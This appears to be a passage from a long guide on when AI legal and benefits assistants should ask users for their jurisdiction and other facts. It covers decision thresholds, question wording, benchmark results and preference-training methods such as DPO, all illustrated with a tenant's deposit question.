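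Asking which state the tenant lives in raises little of either concern. The answer reveals less than an answer about immigration status or a past offence would, and the assistant needs it to find the right law. A policy of giving only general information is weak for the same reason. "Deposit limits vary by state" is true everywhere, but it doesn't tell the tenant what the limit is, and the assistant can't quote a limit without knowing or assuming a place.

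The study is better evidence of what lawyers worry about than of what users need. Eighteen of the experts worked in the United States, and the researchers did not include any clients. The experts also judged the chatbots of 2023, and those who used AI more were more open to detailed, tailored answers.

Under OpenAI's 2025 text, by contrast, models should usually attempt an answer and mention what information would improve it, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant another Rochester. OpenAI classed the reply "Do you mean Rochester, New York, or Rochester, Minnesota?" as a violation.

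If a user asks who is on the roster of "the giants", the model should ask which team they mean or give a comprehensive answer. It may assume the San Francisco baseball team only if it has a reason to, such as a saved memory that the user is a fan.

The decision rule can account for both examples. Let H be 3, since a wrong list of colleges wastes little more than a minute, and keep c = 1 and r = 0.8. The assistant should then ask only if the chance of error is above about 42%. It might be 80% sure that the user means New York but only 45% sure of any one team, so it should assume the state and ask about the team. With H = 20, as in the deposit example, 80% would be far too low to answer without asking. A developer who copied the Rochester example into a legal assistant could therefore teach it to assume a jurisdiction when it should ask.

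The 2025 text also made the advice on clarification a "guideline", OpenAI's term for a default that context or a developer's instructions can implicitly override. An instruction to give only one answer could therefore stop the model from asking. A separate section on legal, medical and financial topics had more authority. It instructed models to provide information without definitive advice and to add a short disclaimer, but a disclaimer does not replace a scope statement.

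The approach probably carries over to the current edition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that edition "philosophically and practically similar" to the old Model Spec, though he complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with hard cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* is more definite, suggesting that developers tell the model to point out when a question is underspecified, and then either ask one to three precise questions or present two or three interpretations with labelled assumptions.

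Written rules don't guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced tests in March 2026 to measure how well they do. Other goals can also conflict with asking. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats, and GPT-5.4 Thinking was meant to deliver what users asked for "with less back and forth". If training treats "in California" as an unnecessary caveat, the assistant could stop saying where its answer applies. GPT-5.4 Thinking can also show its plan before it answers, so the user can correct the place while the model is still working.

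A scope statement takes only a few words, so an assistant should include one whenever it assumes a place. If half of the users given the wrong answer noticed the mismatch and corrected it easily, the harm of assuming would fall from 20 to about 10, and the threshold for asking would double to 12.5%. But the tenant in Cardiff might not notice, because many people don't know that England and Wales have different rules on deposits.

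The assistant can also answer and ask in the same reply, which OpenAI recommended where feasible. This costs less than asking first, because a user whose place the assistant guessed correctly can ignore the question. But users who already have an answer may not bother to reply. Suppose the added question costs only 0.2 and brings a useful reply half the time, with H still at 20 and no allowance for the scope statement. The best choice then depends on the chance that the likeliest answer is wrong:

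| Chance of error | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Answer only |
| 2% to about 13% | Answer and ask in the same reply |
| Above about 13% | Ask first |

When a question about law or benefits gives no clue to the jurisdiction, the chance of error will often be well above 13%. In those cases, the legal experts' instinct to ask first is right, unless there are few enough answers to list.

### When the user can't wait

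Someone who tells an assistant that they might kill themselves needs a phone number that works where they are. The number 988 reaches a crisis line in the United States but not in Britain, where the Samaritans answer 116 123. Even so, a reply that only asked "Which country are you in?" would be terrible, because the person might close the chat.

The decision rule gives the same result if c includes the harm of delay. Suppose the delay does three quarters as much harm as a wrong number, and only half of users would reply. Asking first is then worthwhile only if 0.5(1 − g)H > 0.75H, which requires 1 − g > 1.5. A probability can't exceed 1, so the assistant should never ask first. A question after the help doesn't cause this delay, and the assistant should usually add one if it doesn't know the country.

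In its 2025 text, OpenAI wanted crisis resources to be "ideally tailored to the user's location". Its example of a good reply is for a user in the United States. The model first acknowledges the person's distress, then suggests emergency services or a hotline and gives the number 988 and a text line. If the model doesn't know the country, it could still start by acknowledging the distress, then name the lines for the two or three most likely countries, suggest local emergency services for immediate danger, and ask where the person is. It should label each number with its country. Giving 988 without a label assumes that the user is in the United States, and someone in London who tried it and got no answer might not try again.

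The evidence the assistant already has is also more useful here than in a question about deposits. A crisis line has to work where the person is now, so the phone's location is a better guide than an address in a lease or a saved memory. Even if that location is uncertain, the assistant can list the number for that place first and the others below.

OpenAI's release notes for October 2025 describe an update that made GPT-5 Instant better at recognising distress and pointing people to crisis resources. They don't mention whether those resources matched the user's country. A developer should test that separately for users in several countries, both with and without access to their location.

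Some legal questions are nearly as urgent. A tenant who writes "my landlord is changing the locks right now" needs to know whom to call before the assistant works out which city's ordinance applies. The assistant can suggest calling a local tenants' helpline or legal aid office, or the emergency services if anyone is in danger. It can also advise the tenant to photograph the door and keep any messages from the landlord. It can ask for the city in the same reply, because the tenant will need the local rule within the hour.

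## Asking for the facts and using the reply

Once an assistant decides to ask, it has to word the question so the user can answer it correctly, then find the rule that fits the reply.

### Wording the question

Suppose a tenant has written only, "How large a deposit can my landlord ask for?" A bad clarifying question would be:

> Where are you based, and could you share more details about your situation?

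A good one would be:

> Which state is the home in, or which country if it's outside the US? The limit depends on where the home is.

The bad question is about the tenant instead of the home, so the student in Houston who is about to rent in Brooklyn would probably answer "Texas". Asking for "more details" also leaves the tenant to work out which facts matter, which is hard without legal training. The good question is about one fact that almost every tenant knows, and it makes clear how precise the answer should be. An assistant for British users should offer England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland instead, because a tenant in Cardiff who is asked for their country might say "the UK".

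The good question is closed, which works because the assistant needs a specific fact, the place. If a user writes "my landlord is messing me about over money", the problem could be a deposit, a rent increase or a repair bill, so it is better to start with an open question such as "What happened?", similar to the librarians' neutral questions. The assistant can then ask closed questions about whatever is still missing.

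A question shouldn't suggest its own answer. A tenant who has only dealt with a letting agent may say yes to "Your landlord is a company, right?" without knowing whether it's true.

A short reason shows the user that the assistant needs the fact, but it shouldn't reveal which answer would suit the user. If the assistant explains that only landlords with few properties may take two months' rent, a tenant who isn't sure how many the landlord owns may guess a high number. The assistant can avoid this by saying, "The limit depends on how many homes your landlord rents out."

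### How many questions to ask at once

In *LeCoDe*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how well models draw facts out of a client. They collected 3,696 consultations that Chinese lawyers had given publicly on short-video platforms. Annotators with legal training listed the key facts in each case, about nine on average. The model Qwen-max played the client. It had these facts and replied "unknown" when it wasn't sure of an answer. The model under test could question this client for up to ten rounds before giving advice.

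As the lawyer, GPT-4 obtained 35.9% of the key facts and Qwen-max 39.8%, the highest score for a model without extra training. When the researchers gave critical facts three times the weight of minor ones, the scores rose only to 37.2% and 41.3%, so the models were barely better at finding the most important facts.

In one of the paper's examples, a client's friend is in custody for stealing car tyres. The lawyer asks how many he took, what value the police put on them and whether he has previous convictions. A model's question is about the brand of the tyres, which the client doesn't know and which would be unlikely to change the advice.

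The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on two kinds of question. With questions about a single fact, it obtained 53.8% of the facts in an average of 9.2 turns. When each question could cover up to three facts, it obtained 51.0% in 6.6 turns, over a quarter fewer, and its advice scored almost the same. A real person may be less thorough than a simulated client, though, and answer only the first part of a question.

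When a tenant asks about a deposit, the assistant can ask in one message where the home is and when the landlord asked for the money. It should ask what property the landlord owns only after the tenant says the home is in California, where that affects the answer.

The models in this study date from 2023 to early 2025, so current ones may ask better questions. DeepSeek-R1 obtained only 27.6% of the facts but received the highest overall score for its advice. Some of the listed facts may not have affected the advice, or the model that graded it may have rewarded fluent writing. Every case was Chinese, so the study doesn't test whether models ask about jurisdiction.

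### Free text or a list of options

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Legal Assistant*, describe a system that asks for the location first and then offers multiple-choice questions. It works in five steps:

1. The user types a question and selects a location.
2. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, decides whether the question lacks key information.
3. If it does, the system predicts which facts are missing, using a network of facts and rules extracted from court cases.
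4. A language model writes a question about each missing fact, with options to choose from. The system then checks again and can ask more.
5. The system searches for the relevant laws and writes a conclusion, a legal analysis and suggestions.

A hundred users compared its output with that of three other products, without being told which was which. They rated its accuracy at 4.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for GPT-4o and 3.7 and 3.8 for two commercial legal assistants, and 90% preferred it. Most users can't tell whether a legal answer is correct, so the accuracy rating mainly measures how convincing the answers were. The system also differed from GPT-4o in several ways, so the ratings don't show how much the location or the options contributed.

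Asking every user for a location is simple and reliable, but it wastes time when the place doesn't matter. The system also asks for the user's own location, which would be the wrong place for the student in Houston. A developer could keep the menu and label it "Where is the home?" once the assistant has determined that the question is about housing.

Multiple-choice options save typing and show users which distinctions matter, but they can also force a wrong answer. A tenant who doesn't know how many homes the landlord owns will have to guess unless the list includes "I'm not sure". Free text works better for places, because there are too many to list and people often add something useful, such as "a furnished flat in Fresno, from next week". The assistant has to notice when the text is ambiguous, as with "Cambridge", which could be in England or Massachusetts.

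### Sensitive facts

Some facts could harm the user if other people learned them. The legal experts in the 2023 workshops warned that an opponent in court could obtain what someone had typed to a chatbot. The assistant should therefore ask only for the facts it needs to determine which rule applies.

| What the assistant needs to determine | Asks for too much | Enough |
|---|---|---|
| Whether England's limit is five or six weeks' rent | "What do you earn, and what is your rent?" | "Is the yearly rent £50,000 or more?" |
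| Which version of California's cap applies | "Can you upload your lease?" | "Did the landlord take or ask for the deposit before July 1, 2024?" |
| Whether military service rules out the small-landlord exception | "What is your job?" | "Are you a service member?" |

None of the deposit limits above depends on the tenant's immigration status, so an assistant has no reason to ask about it when answering a question about those limits. Immigration status does matter for many public benefits. If a benefit is open to citizens and five categories of immigrant on the same terms, the assistant can list all six groups and ask whether the user belongs to any of them. The user can then say "yes" without saying which.

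A conditional answer often makes the question unnecessary, because users can find the line that applies to them without typing anything. If the assistant asks, it should offer "I'd rather not say" as an ordinary choice and give the conditional answer to anyone who picks it. It shouldn't treat a refusal as a "no", or guess someone's status from their name or language.

Asking may also achieve less than a developer expects, because a user who takes the risk of disclosing their immigration status could still get the wrong rule. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on questions about SNAP, the US food assistance programme. With web search and follow-up conversation, the models met an average of only 51.7% of the scoring criteria on citizenship and immigration status. That figure comes from six questions, but the benchmark's policy experts also found that models scored lower on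 recent changes to immigrants' eligibility.

### Difficult replies

**The user doesn't know.** If the user can easily find out, the assistant can say where to look. A lease, for example, usually gives the address and start date. If the fact is hard to find, as details of the landlord's other properties may be, the assistant should give a conditional answer instead of rephrasing the question. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, similarly recommend that when a member of the public leaves out the jurisdiction or dates, the system should give limited procedural information and request the specifics.

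A user may name two places in the reply. If a tenant says, "I live in New Jersey but the flat is in New York," only New York's deposit rule applies, and the assistant can say so and continue. But someone who works in two states, or is choosing between flats in two, may need the rules of both states.

Models can then confuse the places. In *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote 385 sets of facts and had lawyers check the outcome of each under Chinese, Californian and German law. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. The contract may need a guardian's approval in China and a legal representative's consent in Germany, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it. Models could often pick the correct three outcomes but still match them to the wrong places. Such an answer would look complete, and each rule in it would be real. An assistant can reduce this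 risk by looking up the law and answering for each place separately before combining the results.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) found a similar weakness in legal research. In July 2025, it tested ChatGPT, three specialised legal products and a group of lawyers on 200 US legal questions. Scores on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction were 14 points lower on average than on the rest. The lawyers also did worse on these questions, but ChatGPT's score didn't drop. Fourteen questions are too few to measure the gap precisely, and one covered all 50 states, which is much harder than comparing two.

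**The user gives a place that doesn't govern the case.** If the assistant asks where the flat is and the student answers "I'm in Houston", the assistant should check whether the flat is there too. The student mentioned Brooklyn earlier, so the mismatch is obvious once the assistant compares the reply with the rest of the conversation. The *VLAIR* study offers some evidence that AI products can do this. One of its questions named the wrong jurisdiction by mistake, and three of the four products, as well as the lawyers, spotted the error and answered under the correct law. Vals AI left the question out of its results because it hadn't meant to test this.

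**If the user gives a date before the law changed,** the assistant should apply the old rule and say that it has since changed. Taranukhin and Shwartz advise applying "the rule in force on the analysis date". If a developer took the analysis date to mean today's date, the assistant would give the May 2024 tenant the wrong limit.

An old date can also make other facts relevant, such as whether the home was furnished, so the assistant should rebuild its list of missing facts after each reply. If the tenant says only "summer 2024", the assistant can ask whether the date was before July 1, since the exact day doesn't matter.

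### Reluctant and mistaken users

Real users may also be evasive, or confident about something that isn't true. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested models with simulated clients like these in *DLawBench*. For each of 461 published court cases, 264 Chinese and 197 American, legal experts wrote one account of what the client believed and another of what the court found. A model that knew only the client's account played the client in four styles. The cooperative client was clear and organised; the dependent one was anxious and deferred to the lawyer; the withdrawn one gave short, evasive answers; and the adversarial one argued.

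Each of 26 models could question the client for up to ten turns before writing a legal memo. A panel of models scored the results, and legal experts agreed with 95.5% of the panel's decisions in a sample of 422.

GPT-5.5 did best, asking 57.6% of the questions that the experts considered necessary and scoring 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 asked 35.5% and scored 0.440. The best models tested date from spring 2026, and their successors may well do better.

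The models did worse with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones. Adversarial clients made much less difference, perhaps because someone who argues still supplies information. A developer who tests only with cooperative simulated users will therefore overestimate how well an assistant gathers facts from anxious or guarded people.

One withdrawn client complained that an online post about suspected child abuse had violated a child's privacy. The client was vague about whether the post had hidden the child's face and whether the authorities had confirmed the abuse. In its memo, Kimi-K2.6 assumed that the face was visible and the abuse report was false. Both assumptions favoured the client, and the memo resolved none of the legal issues the experts had listed. The model should have marked these facts as unknown and explained how each could affect the case.

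In another case, an employee claimed an unpaid bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims, but it too resolved none of the issues. It accepted the client's view that the employer owed the money without first establishing whether any contract or policy promised a bonus. An assistant can ask many relevant questions and still go wrong if it only looks for facts that support the user's theory.

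A tenant in Fresno might write, "My landlord is a company, so a deposit of two months' rent is illegal, isn't it?" The assistant should explain that California's small-landlord exception covers some companies, then ask who owns the company and how many homes it rents out.

*DLawBench* stated in the prompt which country's law applied. Like LeCoDe, it measures how well models gather the facts of a case, but not whether they ask where the case is.

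### Knowing the law of the place

Asking for the place helps only if the assistant then applies that place's law correctly. In *Place Matters*, a study led from the University of Melbourne, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) compared how accurately models described the law in three cities. They rewrote 100 legal problems from Reddit to remove any sign of location, then told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro that each had happened in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models had to answer, cite a law and summarise it. Two qualified lawyers checked the summaries against the laws cited.

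| City | Summaries with any error | Summaries with a serious error | Housing summaries with any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 55% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 61% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 79% |

These figures overstate how often the advice itself was wrong. In one case about a late deposit, a model correctly said that a Californian landlord has 21 days to return the money, but the lawyers recorded a minor error because the model cited the wrong subsection. The differences between cities are more informative, since the problems were the same in each. The models cited the tenancy law of New South Wales, Sydney's state, 32 times and never summarised it accurately. They did better on Australia's national employment law, making errors in 39% of summaries.

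The researchers suggest that models learn less about smaller jurisdictions because people write less about them online. If so, a tenant in a small state may gain little by naming it. The models date from late 2024 and couldn't search the web, so the rates are out of date. But newer models show a similar problem.

Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three income limits in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. The 153 questions covered all 50 states and Washington, D.C., and each named the state. Both models answered 48% to 68% of the questions about pregnant women and infants correctly, but only 21% to 28% of those about parents.

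Feng asked every question twice. On 25 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same wrong figure both times and that figure matched another state's current limit. Claude did so on 10. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's limit for infants as New Mexico's. Some matches may be coincidences. Claude more often gave an old limit for the right state, on 22 questions. Neither model could search, and both ran with little or no reasoning, so a finished product should do better.

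For the parents' limit, the chance that asking leads to the right answer (r in the decision rule) could not have exceeded about 0.28 in this test, even if every user had named their state. The remedy is to look up the law once the user has named the place.

An ordinary web search may not be enough. In the *Public Benefits Bench* study, models met an average of 28.2% of the criteria without search or conversation. Search alone raised this to 32.7%, conversation alone to 52.7%, and both to 58.4%. The large gain from conversation is good evidence for asking questions, although a longer conversation may also give a model more chances to mention something on the scoring list. By October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, had reached 76.9% with both search and conversation.

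The models did worst on questions about local procedures, such as how to reschedule a missed interview. Many offices don't publish these procedures, so asking for the user's county may not lead to the answer. The assistant can still use the county to find the right office's phone number.

### The form of the answer

A good final answer states its scope, gives a dated source and ends with a check on any fact the assistant has assumed. For a tenant who has said that the home is in Fresno, it could read:

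> In California, a landlord who asks for a deposit on a home now can take up to one month's rent. The limit is two months if you aren't a service member and your landlord is an individual, or an LLC owned only by individuals, and owns no more than two rental properties with no more than four homes in total. These limits are in section 1950.5 of the Civil Code and took effect on July 1, 2024. I checked them on December 5, 2026. Did your landlord first ask for the deposit before July 2024? If so, a different limit applies.

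The scope statement should also mention a nearby place that the user could confuse with the one it covers. The tenant in Cardiff might not realize that "for a home in England" excludes them, but they probably would if it said "for a home in England (Wales has different rules)".

The source needs two dates. The date the rule took effect lets someone with an older deposit see that the rule may not apply to them. The date of the check shows how long the law has had to change, which matters if the user returns to the conversation a year later. The assistant should cite only text that it has opened, and confirm that the text supports the answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz warn against sources that are on the right topic but don't support the claim.

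The closing question is about when the landlord asked for the money, which the tenant knows, whereas the librarians' "Does this completely answer your question?" is about something the person may not know.

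## Training with example conversations and preferences

A developer can put much of this advice in a system prompt, but telling a model to ask doesn't teach it when to stop. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, gave GPT-5.4 ambiguous general-knowledge questions and had a simulated user reply. With no instruction about ambiguity, the model made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation. When the researchers told it to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, that average fell to 0.28, but repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83 per conversation. The share of conversations with no wrong assumption and no repeated or irrelevant question fell from 31.8% to 24.6%. The researchers then revised the prompt to fix mistakes found in 600 sample conversations, which raised the share to 39.5%. A careful prompt is worth trying first, but even with the revised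 one, most conversations had at least one of these faults.

The alternative is to train the model on example conversations, on preferences between replies, or on both.

### Why single-turn ratings can discourage asking

A rater who compares two replies to the deposit question can't see how the conversation would continue after a clarifying question, and may also assume without noticing that the user lives in the rater's own state. "One month's rent" looks complete and correct to a rater in California, while a rater in Cardiff might prefer the clarifying question.

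When raters disagree about which response is better, developers commonly go with the majority. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that underspecified tasks contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements in two datasets of human preferences. Reward models trained on this data favored one response about as strongly when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed. If most of the people rating answers to a deposit question live in California, the reward model can learn to score the Californian answer higher wherever the user lives.

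Models that grade replies can have a similar bias. In the same study, a model judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to replies that covered several interpretations of an underspecified request, but 6.94 to clarifying questions. The researchers also looked at some of the most divisive requests in another benchmark and found six underspecified ones where a model had asked for clarification. The clarifying question lost in five of them. Preferring replies that cover several interpretations is reasonable when there are two or three possible answers, but not when there are 20.

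In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) found that 13.8% of the preferred replies in UltraFeedback, a dataset of synthetic preferences, contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. As the researchers trained a model on these preferences, the timing of its clarifying questions in emotional-support conversations matched that of human supporters' questions less and less. But such questions made up less than 1% of its messages before and after training, so the result is weak evidence about how often it asked.

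A more direct test would be to show the same raters a clarifying question on its own and then with the conversation it led to, but none of these studies did this. The explanation is plausible and consistent with the data, but other parts of training may also discourage asking.

### Scoring a question by the answers it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, propose judging the first reply by what happens next. Their method works as follows:

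1. Take a question to which different people have given different correct answers, and treat each answer as the one a particular user expects.
2. Have the model write several possible first replies. The researchers used six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Have a simulated user reply to each clarifying question on behalf of each user.
4. Have a model answer the original question again, using that reply.
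5. Score each clarifying question by the share of users who got the answer they expected, and the direct answer by the share of users it suits.
6. Prefer the reply with the higher score. If a question and a direct answer tie, prefer the direct answer.

For k users, the score of a clarifying question is

(1/k) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

where yᵢ is the answer that user i expects, ŷᵢ is the answer they receive, and the bracket counts as 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise.

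Suppose three tenants, one each in California, New York and Texas, are about to rent from large property companies. The reply "One month's rent" is right for two of them, so it scores 0.67, while "Which state is the home in?" can score 1. If the Texas tenant were in California instead, both replies would score 1, and the method would choose the direct answer. The method therefore discourages asking for the state when it doesn't change the answer.

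The preferences then go into direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from the pairs. Training increases

log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the winning and losing replies, π₀ denotes the corresponding probabilities before this stage of training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training makes the winning reply more probable relative to the losing one. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

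Zhang and colleagues first trained models on examples with clarifying questions written by GPT-4. It based 4,000 on answers people had identified and 4,000 on answers a model had suggested. The preference stage used about 64,600 other questions, all from Google searches. They tested three small models on 1,960 questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that falls if a system misses expected answers or gives unexpected ones.

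| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then trained on single-turn ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then trained on later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Scoring clarifying questions by the later answers beat single-turn ratings by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The test compared clarifying questions only with one another, so it shows that single-turn ratings are worse for identifying good questions. It did not test whether single-turn ratings are biased towards answers over questions.

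For all three models, the gains were larger on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones (7.3 points against 2.5 for Llama 2). The researchers take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models recover answers in general, but hints from the simulated user could also explain it. The simulated user was given the expected answer, and although the researchers discarded replies that contained it, the remaining replies could still hint at it. When training a legal assistant, the developer should tell the simulated user which place the question is about, but not the deposit limit there.

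The last row of the table is the closest to what a legal assistant needs, but its results are weaker. The Llama 2 version's decisions about whether to ask agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions made at the same rate. It did somewhat better at answering directly when it could already answer correctly. The method seems to have taught the models what to ask more successfully than when to ask. It also allows only one clarifying question and no conditional answers.

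### What newer work has added

Some later methods look further ahead. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulates several more turns and scores the conversation on task success, length and interactivity. After training on preference pairs built from these scores, Llama 3.1 8B solved 15.5% of a set of hard maths problems, compared with 12.5% when it was only prompted to ask questions. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model and the work took 10.4% less time. But people can enjoy a conversation even when the assistant gives them the wrong deposit limit, so a legal assistant's score should depend mainly on whether the final answer is correct.

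*Learning to Clarify* (2024) suits cases where the developer already knows whether a fact is missing, because each training item has a label for whether the assistant should ask or answer. A reply that doesn't match the label loses automatically. When the label calls for a clarifying question, the question wins only if the simulated conversation ends in a good enough answer. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026) instead scores each turn of a film recommendation conversation by how much it reduces uncertainty. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) computes rewards during live interaction with a simulated user.

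A model can learn when to ask and still give a wrong answer afterwards. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, trained two small models on example conversations about company finances. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. Afterwards, Llama 3 8B correctly asked 68% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 71%, with almost no increase in unnecessary questions. But when they did ask, they reached the right final answer only 28% and 18% of the time, respectively, partly because they sometimes asked about the wrong thing. Training examples should therefore include the ideal final answer as well as the ideal question.

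### Removing one fact from a complete question

To build examples about jurisdiction, a developer can start with a complete question and an answer that a lawyer has checked, then remove one material fact from the question. The developer gives that fact to the simulated user. A lawyer or a strong model writes the ideal clarifying question and final answer, and a lawyer checks both.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, automate the removal for long office and coding tasks. A model lists the pieces of information in a task and scores each one between 0 and 1 for how critical it is and how easily someone could guess it. The best pieces to remove have the highest priority:

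priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

In a question about a house in Fresno, the city might get a criticality of 1 and a guessability of 0, so removing it would have a priority of 1. If the user also mentioned California law, the state would be easy to guess, so the priority would fall to 0.

The method can delete the information or replace it with something vague. Agents sometimes found vague replacements harder than deletions, because phrases such as "the file" led them to make confident but wrong assumptions. A developer of a legal assistant could replace "in Fresno" with "near my parents" in some examples.

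Pu and colleagues then have agents attempt each altered task several times. They produced 233 altered versions of 13 office tasks. The agents always failed on 146, had mixed results on 54, and reliably worked out what was missing in 15. The other 18 had become different but complete tasks, as when a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users. Similarly, if a developer deletes "for small landlords" from "What is the deposit limit for small landlords in California?", the result is a complete question about the state's general rule, which the assistant can answer without asking anything.

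Repeated attempts at a question are a risky way to test whether a missing place matters. If the model assumes California by default, removing "California" from the question will look harmless. A better test is to replace California with Texas and check whether the correct answer changes.

The simulated user needs strict limits on what it reveals. In LHAW, it reveals a fact only if the model asks about it. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, it also reveals a fact if the model gets it wrong. In both, it tells the model to use its best judgment on anything else. A developer should add some simulated users who reply "I don't know" or give short, evasive answers, because DLawBench found that models did worse with withdrawn clients.

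### Generating cases from the rule

Starting from the law makes it easier to cover every condition. In *PSEBench*, Han, Young and colleagues (2026) did this for Minnesota's rules on which medical accidents hospitals must report. They divided the rules into "clause cards", each covering cases that have the same outcome for the same legal reasons. Each card lists the conditions for that outcome, the facts that establish each condition, and the legal source. A model drafted the cards, and people audited them.

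For each case, one model fills in the facts, drawing realistic detail from a real incident report, and another checks that they satisfy the card. A model then writes the story. To catch mistakes, another model extracts the facts from the story, and a final check compares them with the originals. Some versions leave out facts that determine whether the event is reportable. Separate cards cover events where the rules are unclear and the right response is to say so rather than ask.

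The 146 cards for complete cases, 66 missing-fact variants and 11 cards for unclear rules produced 5,074 cases. Two patient safety experts reviewed 90 of them and agreed with the intended label for 87. The sample is small, but this agreement suggests that auditing a few hundred rules can replace most of the work of labelling thousands of cases.

Every PSEBench case falls under Minnesota's rules, so the place is never missing. A card for deposits should list the place and the date among its conditions. For example, the card for California's small-landlord exception would have a deposit limit of two months' rent as its outcome. Its conditions would be that the landlord and tenant meet the exception's requirements, that the home is in California, and that the landlord first collected or demanded the deposit on or after July 1, 2024.

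### A full set from the deposit question

A model could use that card to write this complete question, dated December 5, 2026:

> I'm about to rent a house in Fresno from a retired teacher. It's the only home they rent out, and I'm not in the military. How large a deposit can they ask for?

The checked answer is two months' rent. The developer can then vary the question as follows.

| Change to the question | Fact given to the simulated user | Ideal first reply | Ideal final answer |
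|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Answer | Two months' rent |
| Remove "in Fresno" | Fresno | Ask where the house is | Two months' rent |
| Remove "in Fresno" | Queens | Ask where the house is | One month's rent |
| Remove "in Fresno" | Austin | Ask where the house is | No statewide limit, but check for a city ordinance |
| Remove "in Fresno" | Leeds | Ask where the house is | Five weeks' rent, or six if the yearly rent is £50,000 or more |
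| Remove "It's the only home they rent out" | User doesn't know | Give both limits | One month's rent, or two if the landlord meets the conditions |
| Remove "retired" | None | Answer | Two months' rent |
| Move "in Fresno" to an earlier message | None | Answer | Two months' rent |
| Ask instead, "My rent is $2,000. How much is two months' rent?" | None | Answer | $4,000 |

The four rows without a place have the same opening question but different final answers, so the model can't succeed by learning that a missing place means California. The ideal clarifying question in each is "Which state is the house in, or which country if it's outside the US?" For the Fresno row, the final answer could read:

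> For this house in California, the landlord can ask for up to two months' rent. The usual limit is one month, but the higher limit applies because your landlord is an individual who rents out only one home and you aren't a service member. These limits are in section 1950.5 of the Civil Code and took effect on July 1, 2024.

The last three rows teach the model not to ask when a detail is irrelevant, when it already has the place, or when no law is involved. Each looks much like a question that needs clarification, so the model can't rely on a word such as "rent" to decide whether to ask. InsufficiencyBench uses similar pairs for testing. *It Depends* (2025) found that after DPO on data that included some clarification cases, a model's replies to clear questions were correct about as often but took more effort to read. It recommends adding more clear questions to encourage direct answers.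 The best proportion of clarification cases is uncertain, though Su and Healey found that varying the share of clarifying turns in their extra training data made little difference.

The same rows can provide preferences. Suppose the question omits Fresno, and the four simulated tenants are equally common. In the table, each first reply's score is the share of tenants who get the right answer, minus a penalty. With H = 20 and c = 1 as before, the penalty is 0.05 for asking a question and the same for reading two extra limits.

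| First reply | Tenants who get the right answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "One month's rent" | Queens | 0.25 |
| "Is the house furnished?" | Queens | 0.20 |
| Limits for California, New York and Texas | Fresno, Queens, Austin | 0.70 |
| "Which state is the house in, or which country if it's outside the US?" | All four | 0.95 |

This assumes that the model falls back on one month's rent after asking about furniture. The best reply scores higher than the other three. Comparing the two low-scoring replies is also useful, because the model learns that an irrelevant question is worse than a guess. The result also depends on who uses the product. If 97% of these tenants were in California, "Two months' rent" would score 0.97, higher than the clarifying question.

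### Dating the answers

An answer key becomes outdated when the law changes. If a developer had written the Fresno example in early 2024, the correct answer to "How large a deposit can they ask for?" would have been different.

The ideal question can also become outdated. For deposits in California, the assistant should have asked whether the home was furnished until July 2024, when the law changed and it became necessary to ask what else the landlord owns. A change in one state's law can also affect whether the assistant needs to ask which state the user is in. If Texas had passed H.B. 2901, its usual limit would have matched those in California and New York, and the assistant would no longer have needed to ask the three tenants of large property companies about their state.

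Each record should therefore have these dates:

- the date of the conversation, which the model should also see
- the applicable date, such as when the landlord demanded the deposit
- the dates when the rule took effect and, if it has ended, when it ended
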